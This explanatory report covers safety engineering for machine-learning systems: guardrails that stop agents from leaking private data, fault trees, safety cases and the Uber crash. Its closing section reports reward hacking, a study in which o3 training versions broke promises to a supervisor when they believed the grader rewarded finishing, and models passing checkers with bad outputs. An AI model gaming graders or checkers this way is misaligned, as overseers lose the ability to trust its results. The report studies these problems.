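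So a full disk might keep the beam on. The lecture's alternative is a small emergency unit that bypasses the event handler for critical tasks and is simple enough for engineers to test and verify. Some risk remains because the unit still needs the door and beam controllers to work, but a failure in the handler or the log can no longer cause this accident.

Isolation is meant to keep faults in less critical parts of a system from reaching the critical ones. In 1997, invalid data in a database caused a division by zero that crashed the network of the USS Yorktown, a US Navy ship, and left the ship unable to move under its own power for three hours. Models need a different kind of isolation because they rarely crash anything. A wrong prediction causes harm when it passes to other components as ordinary data. Kästner therefore advises teams to trace which parts depend on a model, and the course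 suggests asking whether a model doing a critical job could be "demoted" to a less critical one.

### Rules for a calendar agent

Software agents make isolation harder because a language model decides which tools to use and what to send them. Doshi and colleagues, including Kang and Kästner, study an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. The leak occurs without an attacker or a faulty tool.

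The researchers begin with the early steps of STPA. The user values privacy, so notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorizes it. Other attendees value timely news, so the agent must tell them promptly about a change to an event. Neither requirement is precise enough for a program to enforce, because a program can't tell what counts as private. They therefore write stricter specifications. Event details are private to everyone who is not attending, and anything the agent derives from them is at least as private. Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

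Software outside the agent would then intercept each tool call. It would block forbidden data flows, require certain actions, allow safe ones without asking, and ask the user about unclear cases. It needs labels that mark data as private or public, which the researchers propose making compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

They tested the idea in a formal model written in Alloy, a language for checking designs by logic. The checker quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The rules still allowed useful sequences, such as rescheduling an event and emailing the participants. The check only covered sequences up to a limited length, and they had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's calls. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so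 a mislabelled appointment could still reach a colleague.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tried rules of this kind on running agents. The rules, which they call symbolic guardrails, are checks in ordinary program code that reject a forbidden action without a second model judging it. They used three benchmarks, covering airline bookings, a car's voice assistant and medical records. Of the 126 security and safety requirements in scope, these guardrails could enforce 93, and all but five of those needed only simple checks. For example, an airline's booking tool can refuse to cancel a flight that the customer has already taken. In the original benchmark, that rule appeared only in the agent's instructions.

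Without guardrails, agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 78 percent of tasks, depending on the setting. With guardrails they broke none, but that was guaranteed because the researchers counted only violations that the guardrails block. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as before, which is more informative. On the car benchmark, GPT-5's success rate rose from 59 to 72 percent, though some of the gains elsewhere were too small to rule out chance. The researchers think the error messages help, because an agent that learns why a call failed can try something permitted.

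A check that takes a few lines of code is still worth including, even though today's best models would probably break fewer rules than GPT-5 did. The remaining quarter of the requirements, such as not making up information or judging whether a customer has really asked for compensation, is harder to handle because it still depends on a model's judgement. The medical rules came from a language model, not a hospital, so the proportions may be different in practice.

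### Missing events and where to stop

Kästner says that fault trees are never really complete. A list of minimal cut sets therefore covers only the events that someone included in the tree. The door tree, for example, has no event for a motor that keeps closing after the software tells it to stop. That failure and a person in the doorway would form a cut set of two events, as short as the one with the override.

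Analysts choose how far to break events down, and that choice affects the number of events in a cut set. An analyst could replace "manual override" with two events: the model wrongly reports a person, and the operator overrides it without looking at the doorway. The cut set that includes the override would then have three events instead of two, even though the railway hadn't changed. Teams can use the length of a cut set to compare two designs drawn at the same level of detail, but it is a poor way to compare trees by different analysts.

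Kästner's remedy is to draw the tree with people who know the railway and to revise it using lessons from past failures. An operator, for example, might well know that colleagues use the override every evening at one badly lit station.

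## What can a safety case show, and what limits does Kästner admit?

A team that has built guardrails and checks around a model still has to give others reason to believe they work. Even a formal proof about the software can rest on incomplete requirements, so in the book's chapter *Safety* Kästner asks teams for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

### Two kinds of evidence

Developers can offer evidence that the system has behaved safely in the field or that they followed a responsible engineering process. Makers of self-driving cars collect field evidence in simulation, then on closed tracks, then on public roads with a driver ready to take over. Process evidence includes records of the hazard analysis and of how the team mitigated each hazard it found.

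Field evidence is direct, but it is expensive and slow to collect, and a trial can itself hurt people. A rough calculation, not from the book, shows how slow. Suppose a railway wants to show that its doors trap somebody in fewer than one in a million closings. If the doors close n times without trapping anyone, and the closings are independent, the railway can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. It therefore needs about three million closings without trapping anyone. If it changes the software halfway through, it arguably has to start counting again. The result is also an average, and very few of those closings may involve a wheelchair user.

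Process evidence is easier to collect but only indirect. In the autumn 2024 lecture *Safety*, Sherry Wu and Kästner warn that a team can document its process well and still produce an unsafe system. Complete records can show that the team mitigated every hazard it listed, but not that it listed the right ones.

Most safety standards call for both kinds of evidence, though they mainly prescribe development steps. The lecture lists standards for aircraft, cars and medical software, and notes that most were not written with machine learning in mind. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is an exception. According to the 2020 lecture *Safety*, the difficulty with ISO 26262, the main standard for cars, is that it assumes engineers have a specification to test against, which a learned model lacks.

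Kästner gives the example of a novel smart medical device, for which he writes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires several kinds of evidence: that the model is reliable in an offline evaluation, that the whole product is safe and effective in a clinical trial, and that the developers followed state-of-the-art engineering processes. Only the first kind of evidence is about the model alone, which fits his argument. But his account is too strict as a description of medical AI in general. Many devices reach the US market through a shorter route, called 510(k), which often doesn't require a clinical trial because the FDA accepts that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

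Wu and Kästner also doubt how well certification works, since companies have recalled many FDA-certified products after safety incidents. The recalls show that certification misses problems, but not how many accidents it prevents.

### A safety case for the train doors

A safety case, also called an assurance case, combines both kinds of evidence in one argument. The team starts with a claim about the whole system and keeps splitting it into subclaims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The evidence may be a field trial, a test result, a formal proof, an expert's opinion, a protective mechanism in the design or a record of the process.

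The small safety case below is an illustration and does not come from Kästner. Its top claim is that the train's doors are acceptably safe for passengers.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The vision model detects people in the doorway | Accuracy on test images, measured separately for children, wheelchair users and poor light |
| The pressure sensor stops the door if the model misses somebody | Trials with dummies in the doorway |
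| The door stays open if the sensor's software crashes | Tests in which engineers crash the software while the door is closing |
| Operators look at the doorway before they use the override | Written procedure and training records |

Kästner says reviewers of a safety case should ask whether the evidence for each of the lowest claims is strong enough, whether the subclaims together support the claim above them, and whether any subclaim is missing.

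The evidence is weakest in the last row. Training records show that operators attended a course, but not that they look at the doorway at the end of a late shift. The railway could get better evidence by comparing the override log with video of the operators.

The subclaims also don't quite imply the top claim. The model may miss a thin coat strap, and the sensor may miss it too, which trials using only dummies with thick limbs wouldn't reveal. The team needs to add a subclaim that the sensor detects the people and objects the model tends to miss, and to design trials around those cases.

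The table is missing a subclaim that rules out the train moving while a door is open. The third row makes this gap more serious, because a door that stays open after a crash protects passengers only if the train is standing still.

### Aurora's published framework

Kästner refers readers to a much larger example from Aurora, a company that develops self-driving trucks and cars. Aurora claims that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and splits this claim into five:

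- **Proficient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- **Fail-safe:** it is acceptably safe when something breaks or fails.
- **Continuously improving:** the company evaluates and fixes any safety issue it finds that poses an unreasonable risk.
- **Resilient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- **Trustworthy:** the organisation behind the vehicle deserves trust.

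Lower claims are more specific. One is that Aurora measures safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety. Aurora plans to support such claims with test results, peer reviews, audits or assessments, depending on the claim.

The public version of Aurora's framework, updated in January 2023, contains only the top four levels of claims. Aurora says the whole framework has hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence, but Kästner notes that the published documents do not include the evidence. An outsider can therefore look for missing claims but can't judge whether the evidence is strong enough. Three of the five main subclaims also repeat the words "acceptably safe", so splitting the top claim into these five doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Kästner recommends the framework as an example of how to reason about safety, and it is useful for that, but it can't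 show an outsider that the trucks are safe.

### Benefits and criticisms

The main benefit of a safety case is that an outside auditor can follow the argument from the top claim down to the evidence and try to refute it at any point. Companies can also reuse the structure for similar products and argue for security or reliability in the same way.

Critics point out that much of the reasoning is informal. No rule determines how much evidence a subclaim needs, so developers and evaluators may have to negotiate it. Evaluators are prone to confirmation bias and may accept the evidence they are given without asking which hazards are missing. Someone checking the door case could approve all four rows without thinking about the moving train. Readers may also mistake a neat case for a proof and trust it more than the evidence justifies.

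The 2024 lecture adds that developers must redo the case and its evidence when the system changes. This is a particular burden with machine learning because teams may retrain a model often. In the door case, a team with a new model would have to redo the tests in the first row and any trials designed around the old model's mistakes. The crash tests would remain valid if the door software stayed the same. A team that relies less on the model for safety therefore has less evidence to replace after retraining.

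### The Uber crash

Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how weak both kinds of evidence can be. The course's account of the crash relies on a news article. It mostly matches the official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, but it gets one date wrong. The 2020 slides put Uber's change from two operators per car to one in the weeks before the crash, but Uber made the change in September and October 2017, about five months earlier.

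The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it did not correctly predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its designers had programmed it to then delay braking for one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to let the operator take over. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

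Kästner tells teams to expect mistakes like these wrong classifications. The more serious problem was that the system had so little protection against them. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained them for it. A hazard analysis that included a few operators would therefore probably have found the hazard. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving tests because the Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

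That left the operator as the main safeguard. Uber had a rule against using phones, at least three weeks of training, and a camera facing the operator. A safety case could have cited all of these as process evidence that operators watched the road. But managers seldom checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

The field evidence would have looked reassuring too, since Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. By the same arithmetic as for the doors, 50,000 trips without a death would show only that fewer than about one trip in 17,000 is fatal, which is very weak assurance for a car on a public road.

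The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

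### Paperwork and safety culture

Kästner admits that every hazard analysis method may miss hazards and depends on its users' expertise. The 2024 lecture tells students to "anticipate the existence of unanticipated problems", which is good advice but hard to turn into a task that someone can finish.

He also warns that safety engineering can turn into a box-ticking exercise. Developers who only want regulatory approval may fill in an FMEA table with hazards they have already mitigated. This may protect them from liability after an accident, but Kästner thinks it contributes very little to safety. An evaluator who sees only the documents may not be able to tell such a table from one made by a team that took the work seriously.

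His remedy is a safety culture, in which people choose the safer design even if it takes longer or means dropping a feature, raise concerns without being blamed, and investigate accidents to improve their process. Kästner concedes that changing a culture is slow and usually needs strong leadership. A safety case can include evidence of a safety culture, such as a record of launches the company delayed over safety concerns. A mission statement about safety is poor evidence of how managers will behave before a deadline, because it takes little effort to write.

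### Do developers use these methods?

Companies outside regulated industries seldom seem to do formal hazard analysis. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed four people in industry, three consultants and one university instructor. Only one of the eight described a formal, tracked hazard analysis process at their company. Participants mentioned time pressure, small budgets and a reliance on spreadsheets. Some organisations had avoided looking for hazards because knowing about them might make the company culpable. One team left its designer out of the discussions because he did not have "AI" in his job title.

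The instructor taught fault trees but saw no evidence that students used them in later work. This is only one teacher's impression, but it matters because Kästner's project depends on students using the methods in their jobs. The sample is also small and probably unusual. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people through personal contacts and referrals, and those who agreed to talk may care more about hazards than most developers do.

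For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies. They introduced FMEA and STPA for about five minutes each, then discussed each for about ten. Participants liked the structure both methods offered. But they expected adoption to be slow without clear evidence that the methods worked, and one product manager described them as "so far from where our engineering culture is at."

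The participants gave their first impressions of FMEA and STPA and had not used the methods on a product. Most were researchers, advisers or managers working on social and ethical risks, and only two were engineers. The study is therefore better evidence of obstacles inside companies than of how well the methods would work there.

Participants also asked how to analyse a system with no defined use, such as a large language model. Kästner's focus on products partly answers this, since a trail-recommendation assistant has a defined use even if the model behind it does not. It is less useful to a company that supplies the model to thousands of products. Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can settle whether a product should exist. A team could slightly improve the safety of software that guesses people's gender without answering the objections to building it.

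Kästner accepts much of this criticism. Hong and colleagues cite both interview studies and admit that hazard analysis can feel like bureaucratic paperwork when its scope is broad and developers have no technical support. They want to reduce the effort and demonstrate its value, but they recognise that success means nothing goes wrong. A manager choosing between a hazard analysis and a new feature will find the feature much easier to justify.

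### Alignment as a requirements problem

So far, this report has treated the model as a component that makes mistakes. In the alignment problem, a system does well at the objective its designers gave it, but not at what they actually wanted. Kästner considers this mainly a problem of requirements. His example is a sidewalk robot whose objective is to reach its destination fast. It may speed or endanger cyclists because nobody included those concerns in the objective. In reward hacking, a system exploits such a gap. For example, one program learned to pause *Tetris* forever to avoid losing.

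In the book, he argues that careful hazard analysis and system design are the best response to most practical safety concerns. He does not usually consider alignment a serious concern for the products he covers, but he advises teams to ask about harmful objectives during hazard analysis. He says alignment problems might become much more important, and possibly even an existential risk, if anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities).

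That chapter dates from June 2024, and in the lecture a few months later, Wu and Kästner repeat that existential risk is not a real concern for these products. But they also cover reward hacking by language-model agents, and concede that more requirements engineering is unlikely to be the only solution. Kästner's 2026 papers on agents still put much of the protection outside the model, in rules that ordinary software enforces.

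A recent experiment suggests why better requirements may not be enough. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model that came from different stages of reinforcement learning and had not had safety training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns to produce outputs that an automated grader scores highly. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse.

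They then gave the copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Early in training, the model broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so its belief about the grader had come to affect its behavior much more.

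Part of this result fits Kästner's view, because a grader that rewards broken promises has the wrong requirements. But whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that optimizes for a high score behaves just like one that pursues its developers' aims. Developers can't distinguish the two by testing under those conditions, so a good test result is weaker evidence in a safety case than it seems. The experiment does not show how common the problem is in products, because Højmark and colleagues tested training versions with artificially implanted beliefs. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks.

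A rule in ordinary code that blocks a forbidden action works regardless of why the model attempts it. A checker that looks for signs of a mistake is less dependable, because a model that has learned what the checker rewards may produce bad outputs that pass. Kästner's advice to assume that any output may be wrong still applies, but a designer would also have to assume that the wrong outputs may be concentrated where the checker is least likely to catch them.
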